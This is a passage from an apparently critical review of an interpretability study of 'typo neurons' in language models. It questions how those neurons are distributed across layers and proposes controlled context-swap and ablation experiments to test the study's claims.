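The comparison warrants caution because it covers one model family, with 100 examples per group and a single run, and the paper doesn't estimate how much the counts would vary with other examples. The team also selected the top 0.5% of neurons. If they did this separately for each group, the groups have the same total, so a larger share in some layers requires a smaller share in others. In the 9B and 27B models, "more early neurons in failures" and "more early middle neurons in successes" may then be partly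 the same finding.

The two groups also contain different definitions and typos. Rare words and confusing token splits are probably more common among the failures, which could change the distribution of typo neurons without affecting how the model repairs words. A fairer comparison would use the same definition and misspell the same word in both groups, varying only the inserted letter. If "youneg" leads to "cygnet" and another misspelling of "young" doesn't, the difference between the two runs is much more likely to involve the repair.

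### Do the middle layers use the wider context?

Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons in the middle layers are the core of typo-fixing with global context. They infer this from the neurons' position and the four-stage account, in which the middle layers build features that depend on context and begin to turn them into predictions. They didn't test it by removing or changing the context.

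The large number of typo neurons in the middle layers of every model is weak evidence that they concentrate there, because the middle band covers 60% of the depth. If the layers are equally wide and typo neurons were scattered at random, about 60% of them would fall in that band. A model with 10% of its typo neurons in the early layers, 50% in the middle and 40% in the late layers would have the most in the middle, yet its average middle layer would have fewer than its average layer overall.

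The typo heads that Tsuji and colleagues give as examples don't follow their proposed pattern. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the layer 5 head that links synonyms is at about 12% of depth. They describe it as typical of the early middle layers, but by their own boundaries it belongs to the early layers, where repair is supposed to be local. The layer 30 head, which they say fixes typos through local context, is at about 71%, well inside the band they associate with global context. Two heads are too few to refute a claim about thousands of neurons, but they are the only components for which the paper describes both the depth and the kind of context.

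Local work may also continue well past the first fifth of the layers. Kaplan and colleagues could most often read the intended word from misspelt inputs at a layer nearly halfway through Llama 2 7B, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues found that removing context made much difference. A typo neuron in the middle layers could therefore be helping to assemble "young" from its fragments.

It is still reasonable to think that middle layers use context for something, since attention reaches further back there than in the early layers and the classifiers for word meaning were most accurate there. A model has to combine "young" with "swan" at some point, plausibly in the middle layers. But it has to do this for any definition, damaged or not, so it doesn't show that context repairs the word.

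A direct test would keep "youneg" and replace the text before it with unrelated words of the same length. This should change the responses of neurons that use the context to interpret the fragments, but have little effect on neurons that only process the fragments. Researchers could then plot both groups by layer without assuming what each layer does.

### Heads and neurons at each depth

None of the layer tests fully separates the effects of attention heads from those of MLP neurons when the input contains typos. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped whole layers, including both attention and MLP. The blocks skipped and repeated in Qwen3-8B also contained both. If a model is sensitive to changes in its first layer, the cause could be the attention, the MLP or the combination.

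*SHARP* (2025) replaced individual MLP layers with neighbouring ones and left the attention in place. Most replacements barely raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but those at the first and last layers raised it more. This suggests that the sensitivity at the two ends doesn't come from attention alone. But a neighbouring layer may do nearly the same job as the one it replaces, so the result doesn't show that a model could work without either.

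For attention, Yang and colleagues showed that blocking the connections inside a word does the most harm when the block starts in the early layers. Both experiments used correctly spelt text and measured different things, so their results can't show whether heads or neurons matter more at a given depth. To compare them, researchers would need to use the same misspelt inputs while removing first the heads and then the neurons of each layer in turn.

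### Can early and late layers stand in for each other?

Tsuji and colleagues also claim that a model can fix typos from local context when typo neurons are active in either the early or the late layers, even if those in the other group are inactive. Their main evidence is that models from different families have almost the same accuracy with one typo, although their typo neurons cluster at different depths. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B all score between 0.92 and 0.94.

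This supports a modest version of the claim, that neither a large cluster of typo neurons in the early layers nor one in the late layers is necessary for a model to cope with a typo. It doesn't show that the two clusters do the same job, because the families differ in their training and in many other ways, and each may rely on components that the score misses, such as heads and neurons that process every split word.

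The only evidence of a change within a model comes from Gemma 2 with 16 typos, where activity moves from early to late layers. Accuracy falls at the same time, so the late neurons may be reacting to damage that the early layers failed to repair. For late neurons at the damaged word to take over the repair, their output would also have to reach the answer through the few attention heads that remain after them.

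An ablation could test whether the early and late typo neurons can replace each other. Researchers could switch off only the early neurons, then only the late ones, then both, and measure accuracy on clean, split and misspelt definitions each time. If the two groups are interchangeable, removing either one alone should reduce typo accuracy only slightly, while removing both should reduce it by much more than the sum of the two separate losses.
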